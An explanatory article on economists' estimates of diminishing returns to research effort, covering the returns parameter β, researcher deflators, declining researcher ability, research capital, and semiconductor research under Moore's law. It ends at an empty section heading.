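# Field-Level Estimates of Diminishing Returns to Research Effort

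## What the returns parameter measures and how it is calculated

Economists who study long-run growth treat new technology, such as better seeds or denser computer chips, as the product of work by researchers, engineers and inventors. Research has diminishing returns when the same amount of work brings a smaller improvement than it used to. A country then has to keep adding researchers to maintain its growth rate, and add many more to raise it, whether people or AI systems do the research. Economists measure diminishing returns with the returns parameter, β (beta), which is the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% improvement in a technology. Published values range from about 0.2 for computer chips to about 7 for corn, with one small set of crop figures below zero.

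### The US economy since the 1930s

Most of these values come from work by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Their 2017 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, begins with the United States as a whole. They measured progress by the average growth rate, in each decade, of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor, capital and other inputs combined. They measured research effort by taking national spending on "intellectual property products", mostly research and development but also software, music, books and films, and dividing it by the earnings of college-educated men. This converts dollars into the number of researchers they could hire.

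From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth ended somewhat lower than it began. Research productivity, the growth rate of TFP divided by research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 and slower TFP growth for the remaining factor of 1.8. The long-running debate among economists over whether the recent productivity slowdown is real, or permanent, therefore affects only a small part of the result.

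Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s because TFP growth recovered by more than research effort grew, but it was still eight times lower in the 2000s than in the 1960s. Bloom and colleagues concede that both series could be better. Some TFP growth comes from moving workers and capital to more productive uses rather than from invention, and the spending figures leave out foreign research that American firms draw on. Neither correction looks large enough to remove a 41-fold trend. The version that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published under the same title in the *American Economic Review* also finds overall that research effort is rising substantially while research productivity is falling sharply.

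Because nobody can count ideas, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as a proportional improvement, so a steady flow of ideas means steady percentage growth. The paper notes that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. By this definition, a fixed team of breeders that adds two bushels an acre every year has falling research productivity, because two bushels is a smaller percentage of the yield each year.

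### Constant productivity and the alternative

Many growth models of the 1990s and later, starting with Paul Romer's in 1990, assume that research productivity is constant. In symbols, with A for the level of technology, g_A for its yearly growth rate and S for research effort:

g_A = α × S

If α is fixed, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever, and a subsidy that permanently increases their number permanently raises the growth rate. A 23-fold rise in research effort should then have brought a 23-fold rise in TFP growth.

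The alternative lets research get harder as technology advances. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes the idea production function, the equation that links progress to research, with two further parameters. Keeping α in front, it is:

g_A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

The returns parameter β measures how past progress affects the productivity of current research. When A doubles, the growth that a given research staff can produce falls to a half if β is 1 and to an eighth if β is 3. The duplication parameter λ (lambda) measures how progress changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles progress, because some researchers repeat one another's work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that Romer's model is the special case with β = 0 and λ = 1.

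Jones's 2023 workshop slides, *How I Work and Other Random Points*, give a more concrete interpretation of β, from the economist Samuel Kortum. In Kortum's model, each piece of research is a random draw from a pool of possible techniques, and industry uses the best one drawn so far. The chance that a new draw is better than some level A is proportional to A^(−β). With β = 3, a new draw is one-eighth as likely to beat a technique that is twice as good. A high β therefore means the pool holds very few techniques far better than the ones already in use.

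### Growth rates, half-lives and φ

Two rules follow from the function, and most of the published arithmetic rests on them.

Take λ = 1 first. Research productivity is g_A divided by S, which leaves α × A^(−β). When A grows by 1%, this quantity falls by β percent. So if h stands for the percentage by which research productivity falls each year,

h = β × g_A

A field with β = 3 whose technology improves by 2% a year loses 6% of its research productivity every year.

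The second rule concerns steady growth. For g_A to stay constant, the right-hand side of the idea production function has to stay constant too. Rising A pulls it down by β × g_A a year and rising effort pushes it up by λ × g_S a year, where g_S is the growth rate of research effort. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_S

With β = 3 and λ = 1, research staff must grow by 6% a year for technology to grow by 2% a year. After 35 years, the technology is twice as good and the staff is eight times as large. Erdil and colleagues treat the returns ratio, λ/β, as the central quantity in the subject because it determines how much long-run growth each 1% of growth in research effort produces.

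From h comes the half-life of research productivity, the number of years it takes to fall by half:

half-life = ln 2 / h, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage decline

Bloom and colleagues report a half-life of 13 years for research productivity in the US economy. This figure uses the 5.3% annual decline in their summary table; the 5.1% in their text would give nearly 14 years. By their account, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Actual effort grew 4.3% a year, doubling about every 16 years, and TFP growth slipped.

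The doubling time does not depend on λ, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018) note in slides on the same study. Suppose researchers duplicate a good deal of one another's work, so that λ is one half. Then the historical rise in staff added much less useful research than the headcount implies, and research has been getting harder more slowly than it seemed. But future recruits will duplicate work at the same rate, which raises the number needed. When growth is steady, these two corrections cancel exactly, so a country needs as many recruits as it would if there were no duplication.

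Jones also uses "half-life" for a different quantity. When a country permanently raises the share of its people who do research, growth jumps and then falls back towards its long-run rate, and this second half-life is the time it takes to fall halfway. If growth starts at 2% and the long-run rate is 1%, the half-life is 14 years with β = 3 and 203 years with β = 0.2. The 14 years here is unrelated to the 13 years above. Where β is low, a one-time, permanent increase in that share keeps growth above its long-run rate for a very long time.

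Many papers write the same function with φ (phi) in place of β. They put the absolute yearly change in A on the left, rather than the percentage change, and A^φ on the right. Dividing through by A shows that the two forms are identical, with

φ = 1 − β

Jones, who has used both forms, estimates that β for the US economy is about 3 if λ is 1, which makes φ about −2. A negative φ means that past discoveries make even a fixed absolute improvement harder to find, not just a fixed percentage improvement. For computer chips, β is 0.2 and φ is 0.8, so as chips have advanced, it has become much easier to add a given number of transistors but harder to add a given percentage. Readers comparing papers should check which parameter each one reports, because "0.8" for chips in one paper and "0.2" in another are the same finding.

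### Why chips have the lowest β

Semiconductors seem at first to be the worst case of all. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a growth rate of 35% a year, and by 2014 the industry needed 18 times the research effort to keep that up. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy at large. Yet when Bloom and colleagues calculate β, chips come out lowest of everything they studied:

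- Computer chips: a decline of about 7% a year, divided by output growth of 35%, gives β = 0.2.
- The US economy: a decline of about 5% a year, divided by output growth of about 1.5%, gives a β above 3.

Fields are easier to compare by counting doublings instead of years. Chip density grew 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, doubling nearly 22 times. Research productivity fell 18-fold over the same period, or about 12% per doubling. TFP grew 1.5% a year and only about tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 90% per doubling.

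The yearly decline, h, is therefore a poor guide to how hard a field is. In a field with steady growth, h equals the growth rate of research effort, whatever the value of β. It was high in semiconductors because firms kept adding researchers, who advanced the technology so fast that they quickly used up the easier improvements. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand explains the spending, since almost every industry uses computer chips and better ones were worth the rising cost.

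Any such ranking calls for caution because β depends on how output is measured. A 1% rise in transistors per chip is a very different achievement from a 1% rise in national TFP. If engineers measured chips by some quality that grows half as fast as the transistor count, the same history of research spending would give a β twice as high. As a partial test for choosing the measure, Erdil and colleagues note that the function suits a quantity that grows exponentially, at least eventually, when research effort does. This rules out some candidates but does not settle the choice among quantities that grow exponentially at different rates.

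### Two ways to calculate β

The two rules above give two ways to calculate the returns parameter. One divides the rate of decline in research productivity by the growth rate of output (h / g_A). The other assumes steady growth and λ = 1, and divides the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of output (g_S / g_A). The two agree for chips, because Bloom and colleagues took chip growth to be a constant 35%, but they can differ a lot in other fields.

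| Field and period | Output growth, per year | Effort growth, per year | Productivity decline, per year | β from productivity decline | β from effort growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 1.5% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 1.4% | 7.8% | 9.9% | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 1.2% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 6.3 | 6.8 |

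The first four columns of numbers come from Bloom and colleagues, though the crop growth rates are calculated from their values of β. The last column is calculated by dividing unrounded figures. The figures for both crops use the narrower of two measures of research effort, which covers work on the seed itself.

The two calculations give different results for corn because yield growth slowed. Research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold while research productivity fell 52-fold, and the difference is a 2.3-fold fall in yield growth. The first calculation treats that slowdown as evidence that research got harder, while the second leaves it out. Soybean yield growth rose by about a quarter, so productivity fell by less than effort rose, and the second calculation gives the higher β.

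If the idea production function is correct and λ is 1, the first calculation is the right one, because h = β × g_A holds every year, whether or not growth is steady. In practice, though, it depends heavily on the growth rates at the beginning and end of the period, which are noisy. A few good harvests around 1969 would inflate the apparent decline. The calculation also fails to isolate β when λ is below 1, because research productivity then falls partly from duplication, and h / g_A equals β + (1 − λ) × g_S / g_A. For the US economy, a λ of three quarters would lower the estimate of β from 3.4 to about 2.7.

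The second calculation is less sensitive to the end points, but it gives β/λ rather than β, and only under steady growth. Erdil and colleagues call the ratio of growth rates the "naive" method, say it suits rough estimates, and attribute it to the 2020 article. That description fits the steady-growth formula that Bloom and colleagues set out but not their figure for corn, because 7.2 comes only from dividing the productivity decline by output growth.

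The choice of calculation changes the estimate of how many researchers a target requires. To keep corn yields growing at their average rate of 1.4% a year, research effort has to grow by 9.9% a year under the first calculation and by 7.8% under the second. Over a decade, research effort would have to reach 2.7 times its starting level under the first and 2.2 times under the second.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout. They argue that dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented recruits, that economists have not agreed on a value for λ, and that a gradual expansion of research should cause less duplication than a sudden one. Halving the growth of effort, which they regard as an extreme adjustment, would change the size of β considerably, but research productivity would still fall in most of their cases.

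### Why economists study single fields

The national figures already show a 41-fold decline. The reason to count corn breeders as well is an objection that several economists, among them Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and Alwyn Young, raised in the late 1990s. Jones says he wrote the study in response to it.

The objection is that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, and each kind needs its own researchers. For example, an economy might grow from 1,000 researchers across 100 product lines to 23,000 across 2,300, with ten researchers on each line throughout. If ten researchers always improve a line by 2% a year, overall productivity keeps rising by 2% a year, but research productivity in the national figures falls 23-fold, even though no team has become less effective. The national figures would then be misleading, and a subsidy that put more researchers on each line would still raise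 growth permanently, as the older models concluded.

This can be settled with data on a single line of research, but not with national data. In semiconductors, chip density kept growing at 35% a year despite an 18-fold rise in research effort. If research productivity had been constant, that rise would have increased growth to 630% a year.

Field studies are open to the opposite objection. Every line may run into diminishing returns while growth continues because people keep inventing new lines, such as steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor. A study of corn would miss this, so the national figures are useful again. Bloom and colleagues take the extreme case, in which no existing product ever improves and all growth comes from new ones. A then stands for the number of product lines and S for all the country's researchers. Constant productivity again requires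 growth to rise in step with total research effort, which it has not done.

One narrow possibility remains, that research on existing products accounts for the whole increase in effort while a constant number of people invent new products with constant success. Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely, and firms in a growing economy would seem to have little reason not to expand the one kind of research that was not getting harder. In their 2018 slides, they also acknowledge a narrower version of the original objection, that there may be many varieties within corn or computer chips, each with its own small and constant research staff. No field study can rule that out completely, because an economist can always divide a field further.

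The calculated β may also reflect causes other than ideas running out, because the rule h = β × g_A attributes the entire decline in research productivity to the advance of the technology. Bloom and colleagues list other possible causes: established firms may spend more on research that only protects their market position, regulation may have grown heavier, and engineers may have turned to goals that the output measure misses, such as chips that use less power. If any of these accounts for part of the decline, β overstates how fast ideas run out. It can still describe how much research a field has needed in the past, but a forecast based on it assumes that the other causes will keep growing along with the technology.

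## Turning research spending into a number of researchers

Most long-run records of research are in dollars. Companies publish their research and development spending, and governments publish national totals, but few sources count researchers over several decades. Economists therefore estimate research effort by dividing spending by a wage or income series, called a researcher deflator. A deflator that grows faster gives slower growth in research effort and a lower β.

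### Why economists divide by a wage

Economists usually compare spending across years by dividing it by a price index. This removes inflation but leaves in the growth of real wages. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers for 50 years and improves its product by 2% a year, while real wages rise by 2% a year. Its inflation-adjusted budget grows 2.7-fold. An economist who divided the 2% improvement by that budget would conclude that research productivity had fallen by 63%, even though the same number of people produced the same growth every year. Dividing the budget by the wage instead gives 100 researchers in every year.

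Wage growth accounts for about a quarter of the growth in inflation-adjusted US research spending. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, calculate that this spending grew by 3.3% a year from 1968 to 2019. The average research wage grew by 0.8% a year, so spending divided by the wage grew by about 2.5% a year.

Research budgets also pay for instruments, materials and computers, and it is less obvious why anyone should divide those by a wage. Bloom and colleagues justify it with what economists call a "lab equipment" model. The economy makes a single good, which people can consume, invest or use up in research. Research spending, R, is an amount of this good and covers staff and equipment alike. Each unit of it adds a fixed amount, α, to the level of technology:

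yearly change in A = α × R

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = α × R / A

A 1% improvement therefore costs twice as many goods once technology has doubled. Growth can still continue at a constant rate, because better technology also makes the economy richer. With K for capital, L for the number of workers and θ for a constant between 0 and 1, output is

Y = K^θ × (A × L)^(1−θ)

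which rearranges to

Y = (K/Y)^(θ/(1−θ)) × A × L

If the country spends a fixed share, s, of its output on research, then R = s × Y. Substituting this into the growth equation cancels A:

g_A = α × (K/Y)^(θ/(1−θ)) × s × L

In the long run, the ratio of capital to output approaches a constant. A constant population that devotes a constant share of output to research then produces constant growth forever, so β is zero by construction.

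Dividing growth by undeflated spending misses this. From the second equation, g_A / R equals α / A, which falls at the same rate as technology advances. Since research productivity declines by β × g_A each year, an economist would report a β of 1 for an economy where it is really 0. Deflating R by the wage removes the error. The wage in this model is proportional to output per worker, so it rises in step with A, and R divided by the wage is proportional to s × L, which stays constant. An "effective researcher" is therefore the amount of research inputs that one person's pay can buy, and that pay buys more equipment as the country grows richer.

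The same reasoning applies to any deflator. If the deflator grows x percentage points a year too slowly, measured research effort grows x points too fast, research productivity appears to fall x points too fast, and the estimate of β is too high by x / g_A.

Dividing research spending by the economy's average wage also works for a single product in models where the number of products grows with the population. In some related models, wages rise both because products improve and because there are more of them. Research productivity measured this way should then rise over time if returns are constant, so Bloom and colleagues regard a measured decline as evidence against those models too.

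### The income of male graduates

Bloom and colleagues measure graduate earnings as the mean personal income of men with at least a bachelor's degree or, before 1991, four or more years of college, using data from the US government's Current Population Survey. The series starts in 1939, and they extend it back through the 1930s with nominal GDP per person.

They apply this American series to research done elsewhere, including chip research at Samsung and Toshiba and worldwide spending on agricultural research. The result is the number of researchers that the spending would hire at American salaries. A dollar hires more people where pay is lower, so if research has moved towards lower-paying countries, the actual head count has grown faster than the measured effort.

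The authors acknowledge another flaw in Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. Average graduate income then grows more slowly than the pay of a graduate of fixed ability, and dividing by it gives too many researchers in later years. This overstates both the rise in research effort and the fall in research productivity. (The appendix has "the rise in research productivity" at this point, but the argument only works for research effort.)

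To test how much this matters, Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with two other deflators. One adds 1 percentage point a year to the growth of graduate income, as a rough correction for falling ability. The other is nominal GDP per person, which can be used in the lab equipment model because wages in that model are proportional to it.

| Field and period | β, baseline | β, wages growing 1 point faster | β, GDP per person |
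|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| US farm productivity, 1970–2007 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The crop rows again use the narrower, seed-only measure of research. The baselines for wheat and farm productivity come from adding the extra point back to the declines in the appendix. The 3.1 for the US economy comes from the 2020 article and is lower than the 3.4 calculated in the previous section because it implies TFP growth slightly above 1.6% a year instead of 1.5%.

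The differences follow the x / g_A rule. Chip density grew 35% a year, so one point of wage growth changes β by only about 0.03. Wheat yields grew about 0.9% a year, so the same point changes β by 1.1. The proportional change in β is largest where research productivity was falling slowly to begin with. Cotton's β falls by more than a third, and corn's by only about an eighth. When the measure of research includes crop protection, cotton's β is negative even at baseline and falls to −1.7 and −1.8 under the alternatives.

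Dividing research spending by GDP per person instead of male graduates' income lowers β by about as much as the deliberate correction does. The declines in the appendix imply that GDP per person grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster than male graduates' income between 1971 and 2014. An economist who chose GDP per person because it was easier to find would therefore get clearly lower estimates for most fields.

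Bloom and colleagues describe the results as broadly similar, in part because the declines are so large. That is fair for their question, whether research productivity is constant, because every field that shows a decline at baseline still shows one. The choice of deflator matters more for a forecast. Deflating by GDP per person reduces the rise in research effort that corn would need over a decade from 2.7-fold to 2.4-fold.

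For the US economy with faster wage growth, the appendix table gives a decline of 4.1% a year and a half-life of 13 years, but a 4.1% decline implies a half-life of 17 years. The β of 2.5 in the same row fits the 4.1% decline, so the half-life is probably the error. Anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the deflator doesn't affect how often the country must double its research effort.

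### Counting heads instead

Where governments have counted researchers directly, we can check deflated spending against the counts. In the 2019 appendix, Bloom and colleagues find that their series for the United States is very similar to the number of full-time-equivalent researchers. Growiec and colleagues find a somewhat larger gap in their own data for 1968 to 2019, with research labor growing by 2.1% a year and wage-deflated spending by about 2.5%. Over the whole period, those rates compound to a 2.9-fold and a 3.4-fold increase. Inflation-adjusted spending rose 5.3-fold, so dividing spending by a wage removes most of the gap between growth in spending and growth in research labor.

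The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has also risen quickly, growing 3.4-fold since 1981. With China and Russia included, the total rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues conclude that measuring effort by these broader counts would make the fall in research productivity at least as large. For individual diseases, they measure effort by counting scientific publications rather than people or money.

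A head count counts every researcher equally, whereas deflated spending is meant to give weaker researchers less weight. If this adjustment works, the close match between the two series would suggest that average talent has hardly changed.

### Less able recruits

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024), the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the adjustment does not work. They point out that spending gives weaker researchers less weight, but dividing by an average wage removes that weighting.

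Suppose a country starts with 100 researchers who each have one unit of ability, and a unit of ability earns $100,000 a year. Later it has 400 researchers with an average of half a unit each. Total research ability has doubled, from 100 units to 200, and so has annual spending, from $10 million to $20 million. But the average wage has fallen to $50,000, so dividing spending by the average wage gives 400, which is just the number of researchers. Research effort therefore appears to have quadrupled.

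The right deflator would be the pay for one unit of ability, but calculating that from average wages requires knowing average ability. On this argument, the match between head counts and deflated spending is not evidence that talent has held steady, because both series measure only the number of researchers.

To estimate how ability has changed, Ekerdt and Wu define researchers as people in science and engineering jobs who name research or development as their main activity. They take these answers from the National Survey of College Graduates and use census data on occupations to extend the series back to 1960. Researchers rose from 0.6% of the labor force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017, while the share of graduates who do research fell from 5.6% to about 3.7%. The research workforce grew because graduates rose from about 10% of workers to 37%.

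In their model, people differ in a general ability that raises their pay in any graduate job, and in their specific abilities for research and for other graduate work. They choose whether to attend college and then which kind of job to take. When college becomes more attractive, people with less general ability start to enroll, and some of them become researchers. Ekerdt and Wu infer how much weaker these recruits are from two patterns in earnings:

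- **The spread of pay.** If new graduates are much weaker than earlier ones, graduate pay should become more unequal as college expands. Between 1960 and 2017, the variance of log earnings rose by 0.21 among researchers and by 0.24 among other graduates.
- **People who change jobs.** In surveys that followed the same people between 2010 and 2015, those who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed. Those who moved into research had earned about 20% more than the graduates who stayed in other work. People on the borderline thus seem to be weaker than the typical researcher but stronger than the typical graduate elsewhere.

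They estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, almost entirely because of the expansion of college. In the July 2026 appendix to a revised version, Ekerdt and Wu put the fall at 53% by 2021. Both figures compound to about 1.2% a year. (The 2024 paper gives 0.86%, which is 49% divided by 57 years without compounding, but its results for β reflect the compound rate.)

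With TFP growth of 1.5% a year, this lowers β from 1.7 to 0.9, because the number of researchers grew by about 2.6% a year but total research ability grew by only about 1.4%. The 1.7 is below the 3.1 in the table because Ekerdt and Wu begin in 1960 instead of 1930 and divide the growth of effort by the growth of output, which leaves out the slowdown in TFP. The abstract of the revised *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* puts the decline in research productivity at half of what earlier work had found.

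Bloom and colleagues' rough correction of 1 point a year is close to this estimate of 1.2, so the middle column of the table shows approximately how falling ability would change β in each field. This assumes that corn breeders and chip engineers became less able at the same rate as American researchers in general, but nobody has measured the decline field by field.

Ekerdt and Wu call this source of diminishing returns transitional. Average ability falls while the share of workers in research is rising, because each expansion brings in less able researchers. Once the share levels off, the mix of abilities stays the same even if the population and the number of researchers keep growing. Duplication of work, by contrast, depends on the number of researchers, so it gets worse as long as that number rises. If population grows by 1% a year, the correction raises predicted long-run income growth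 from 0.58% to 1.08% a year.

The model's weakest assumption is that selection caused the entire increase in pay inequality among graduates. Pay could also have become more unequal because employers came to value the same differences in ability more highly, in which case the model would exaggerate the fall. A 1% error in the measured increase in inequality for either group changes the estimate by nearly 0.8%. The estimated fall from 1970 to 2021 is 38%, or 32% if the model treats differences in pay and career choice between foreign-born and American-born workers as reflecting differences in ability.

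Other evidence points the same way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu concede that this could partly reflect how much more an inventor now has to learn before reaching the frontier. That would be a case of ideas getting harder to find, the explanation they are trying to separate out. Test scores are stronger evidence because young people take the tests before their careers begin. Scientists and engineers from a cohort first surveyed in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on a US military aptitude test than those from a 1979 cohort, while other workers showed no such change.

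### Equipment as a separate input

Growiec and colleagues object to counting only researchers, or combining researchers and equipment into one number. They treat research capital, the accumulated stock of past research investment, as a separate input. They calculate each year's stock by reducing the previous year's by 15% for wear and obsolescence, then adding new investment, adjusted for inflation. They measure output by the number of US patent applications.

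*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, an earlier version of the study by Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, uses a broad measure of research labor. It adds up hours worked in occupations that range from physicists and engineers to dentists, pharmacists and computer support staff, because no long-running survey records how much research each occupation does.

They estimate the elasticity of substitution between research capital and research labor at 0.7 to 0.8. This is the percentage by which laboratories change their ratio of capital to labor when the relative cost of the two changes by 1%. A value below 1 means the inputs are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. They also find that research labor became about 1% more productive each year, while the productivity of research capital rose and fell in cycles.

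These results show no long-run decline in research productivity. Patent applications grew by 3.2% a year, while research capital grew by 3.4% and research labor by 2.1%, or about 3.1% with the productivity gain included. Growiec and colleagues conclude that ideas themselves have not become harder to find, but that finding them takes better equipment, which has been in short supply.

Much of the disagreement with Bloom and colleagues arises because Growiec and colleagues measure output by counting new patents rather than proportional improvements. When they instead divide new applications by the stock of patents in force, which is closer to a growth rate, output per unit of research labor falls by 1.3% a year, and output per effective researcher falls by 1.6%. Firms may also have become more willing to patent their inventions. Growiec and colleagues checked for this using breakthrough patents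 and a quality-adjusted measure of TFP, and report that their results largely hold.

Even if they are right about equipment, past progress cost as much as Bloom and colleagues calculated, because wage-deflated spending already includes the money that went on equipment. The elasticity matters more for estimates of what extra researchers, human or AI, could achieve without extra equipment. As an illustration, take an elasticity of 0.75 and give capital, K, and labor, N, equal weight:

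output = [½ × K^(−1/3) + ½ × N^(−1/3)]^(−3)

If labor and capital both start at 1, output is 1. Increasing labor tenfold while holding capital fixed raises output to only about 2.5, and no amount of labor can raise it above 8. That ceiling is about 5 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, and 16 if it is 0.8.

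## Semiconductors and Moore's law

The estimate for computer chips hardly changes with the choice of deflator, but it varies more with the choice of firms. Bloom and colleagues report an 18-fold fall in research productivity, which shrinks to 8-fold in their most cautious estimate and grows to about 350-fold if Intel alone represents the whole industry.

### Counting transistors and research

Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer's main processor doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that carry out a chip's calculations. Bloom and colleagues measure output by transistor count and assume that it doubled every two years throughout the period. They could have used computing performance per watt or the cost of computing, but chose the original and most famous version of the law. Their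 growth rate of 35% a year assumes continuous compounding (ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35) and is equivalent to a 41% increase from one year to the next.

The estimate of research effort starts with the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms from around the world and 11 companies that make equipment for chip factories. Most of the figures come from Compustat, a database of company accounts. A few, including some for Samsung and Siemens, come from the companies' annual reports.

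Many of these companies also do research unrelated to chips, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the share that went to chips. If 20% of a company's US patents were in the semiconductor class, they counted 20% of its research spending. Their broad measure applies this rule only to conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung, and counts all research spending by specialists such as Intel. Their narrow measure applies the rule to every firm.

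In two further versions, they halved the weight of the conglomerates and of newer firms such as Micron, which concentrate on memory chips or on chips for televisions and cars. They did this because even these companies' semiconductor patents may cover work that contributes little to Moore's law. The β column below shows each annual decline divided by 35%.

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Decline per year | Half-life (years) | β |
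|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10.3 | 0.19 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 14.5 | 0.14 |
| Narrow, conglomerates halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12.3 | 0.16 |
| Broad, conglomerates halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9.1 | 0.22 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 | 0.39 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 | 0.39 |

The narrow measure grows more slowly mainly because chip companies diversified. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8% by 2010, so the measure excludes most of Intel's later research spending. It probably excludes too much, because patent share is a rough guide to spending. A new manufacturing process can cost far more to develop than most other things a company patents. The measure's 8-fold rise is therefore best read as a lower bound on how much the counted firms expanded their chip research.

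Halving the conglomerates' weight makes the rise in research effort larger, so it is not a cautious adjustment. The conglomerates must have done a bigger share of the industry's research in 1971 than in 2014, so halving their weight lowers the starting level by a larger percentage than the final one.

The Intel figure is misleading because it compares the progress of a whole industry with the research of one young firm. Intel did only 0.4% of semiconductor research in 1971, and transistor counts in the following years also depended on research done elsewhere. Intel's research then grew about 43 times as much as the industry's on the same narrow measure. If its share began at 0.4%, it ended at roughly 17%, so much of Intel's growth came from doing a larger share of the industry's research. Adding AMD, which was also small at the start, changes almost nothing.

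Without the two Intel rows, β lies between 0.14 and 0.22. To keep transistor counts doubling every two years for another decade, the industry would need 1.6 times as much research effort at the lower end and 2.1 times as much at the upper end. Allowing for duplicated work has a similar effect to choosing a narrower measure. With λ at three quarters, Bloom and colleagues find a decline of 5.1% a year, which gives a β of 0.15.

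### Possible errors in the estimate

Missing data from the early years would exaggerate the decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tried to reduce it by including companies that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. If they still missed half of the research done in 1971, effort rose 9-fold instead of 18-fold, and β is about 0.15. Research productivity would have been constant only if they missed about 94% of the 1971 research.

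The assumption of steady 35% growth matters less. If growth had instead fallen from 40% a year in 1971 to 30% in 2014, research productivity would have fallen 24-fold, and β would be 0.21 instead of 0.19. Bloom and colleagues are right that any slowdown before 2014 would strengthen their conclusion, but only a severe one would change β much.

Chipmakers also benefit from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, that their own research budgets did not pay for. Bloom and colleagues argue that these spillovers cannot explain the decline they find in research productivity, because outside help raises measured productivity. Their argument holds if outside help kept pace with the industry's own research. If chipmakers in the 1970s relied largely on discoveries made elsewhere, and their successors had to pay for more of the science themselves, measured productivity would fall even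 if research had become no harder.

One kind of outside help has certainly grown, because engineers now design chips and run factories with far better computers. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that a modern chip factory could not exist without them. The estimate of β already includes this benefit, since it measures how much harder research became even with better tools. The underlying problems may therefore have become harder faster than 0.2 implies.

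Guzey and colleagues also object to defining an idea as a percentage gain. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because engineers were adding over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. But the definition doesn't affect estimates of how many researchers the next doubling will take, since a doubling in 2014 required 18 times as many as in 1971 under either definition.

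A more serious challenge is that much of the 18-fold increase may have gone into other things. Guzey and colleagues construct a hypothetical case in four steps:

1. They use the narrow measure, which reduces the increase from 18-fold to 8-fold.
2. They suppose that half of today's semiconductor research concerns products such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold increase.
3. They suppose that the best engineers left for software companies and that the average chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, which leaves no increase at all.
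4. They suppose that older, more bureaucratic firms make each researcher half as effective, in which case ideas have become twice as easy to find.

They call it extremely unlikely that the research needed for a doubling actually stayed constant, but argue that a few plausible corrections can add up to a factor of 18.

Only the first step uses data on the chip industry. The third relies on studies of mathematically gifted young Americans, in which those in the top 0.25% were about six times as likely to obtain a patent as those just inside the top 1%. Guzey and colleagues assume that the typical chip researcher fell by half a percentage point within this group. Ekerdt and Wu estimated that the average ability of American researchers in general declined by about 1.2% a year, which would reduce it by a factor of only 1.7 over these 43 years. Using 1.7 instead of 4 gives a 2.4-fold increase in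 research effort after the third step and a β of about 0.06.

Even that may correct twice for the same thing. If chipmakers lost their best people to software and hired cheaper ones, their research spending would already be lower, while the deflator, which covers all male graduates, would hardly change. Guzey and colleagues respond that pay varies far less than talent. At the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, the highest salary in 1956 was only five times the lowest. This is a fair reason to think the built-in correction is too small, but it doesn't show by how much. The fourth step differs because bureaucracy would explain why the industry needed more researchers but wouldn't reduce the number it needed.

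According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, chip research could be as productive as ever only if the share aimed at packing in more transistors had fallen from 100% around 1970 to about 5% by 2015. Some research certainly moved to other goals, such as saving power, so the true β for transistor counts is probably below 0.2. But a fall to 5% is hard to believe, because the industry treated doubling the transistor count as a target for its research programs.

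### Productivity instead of transistors

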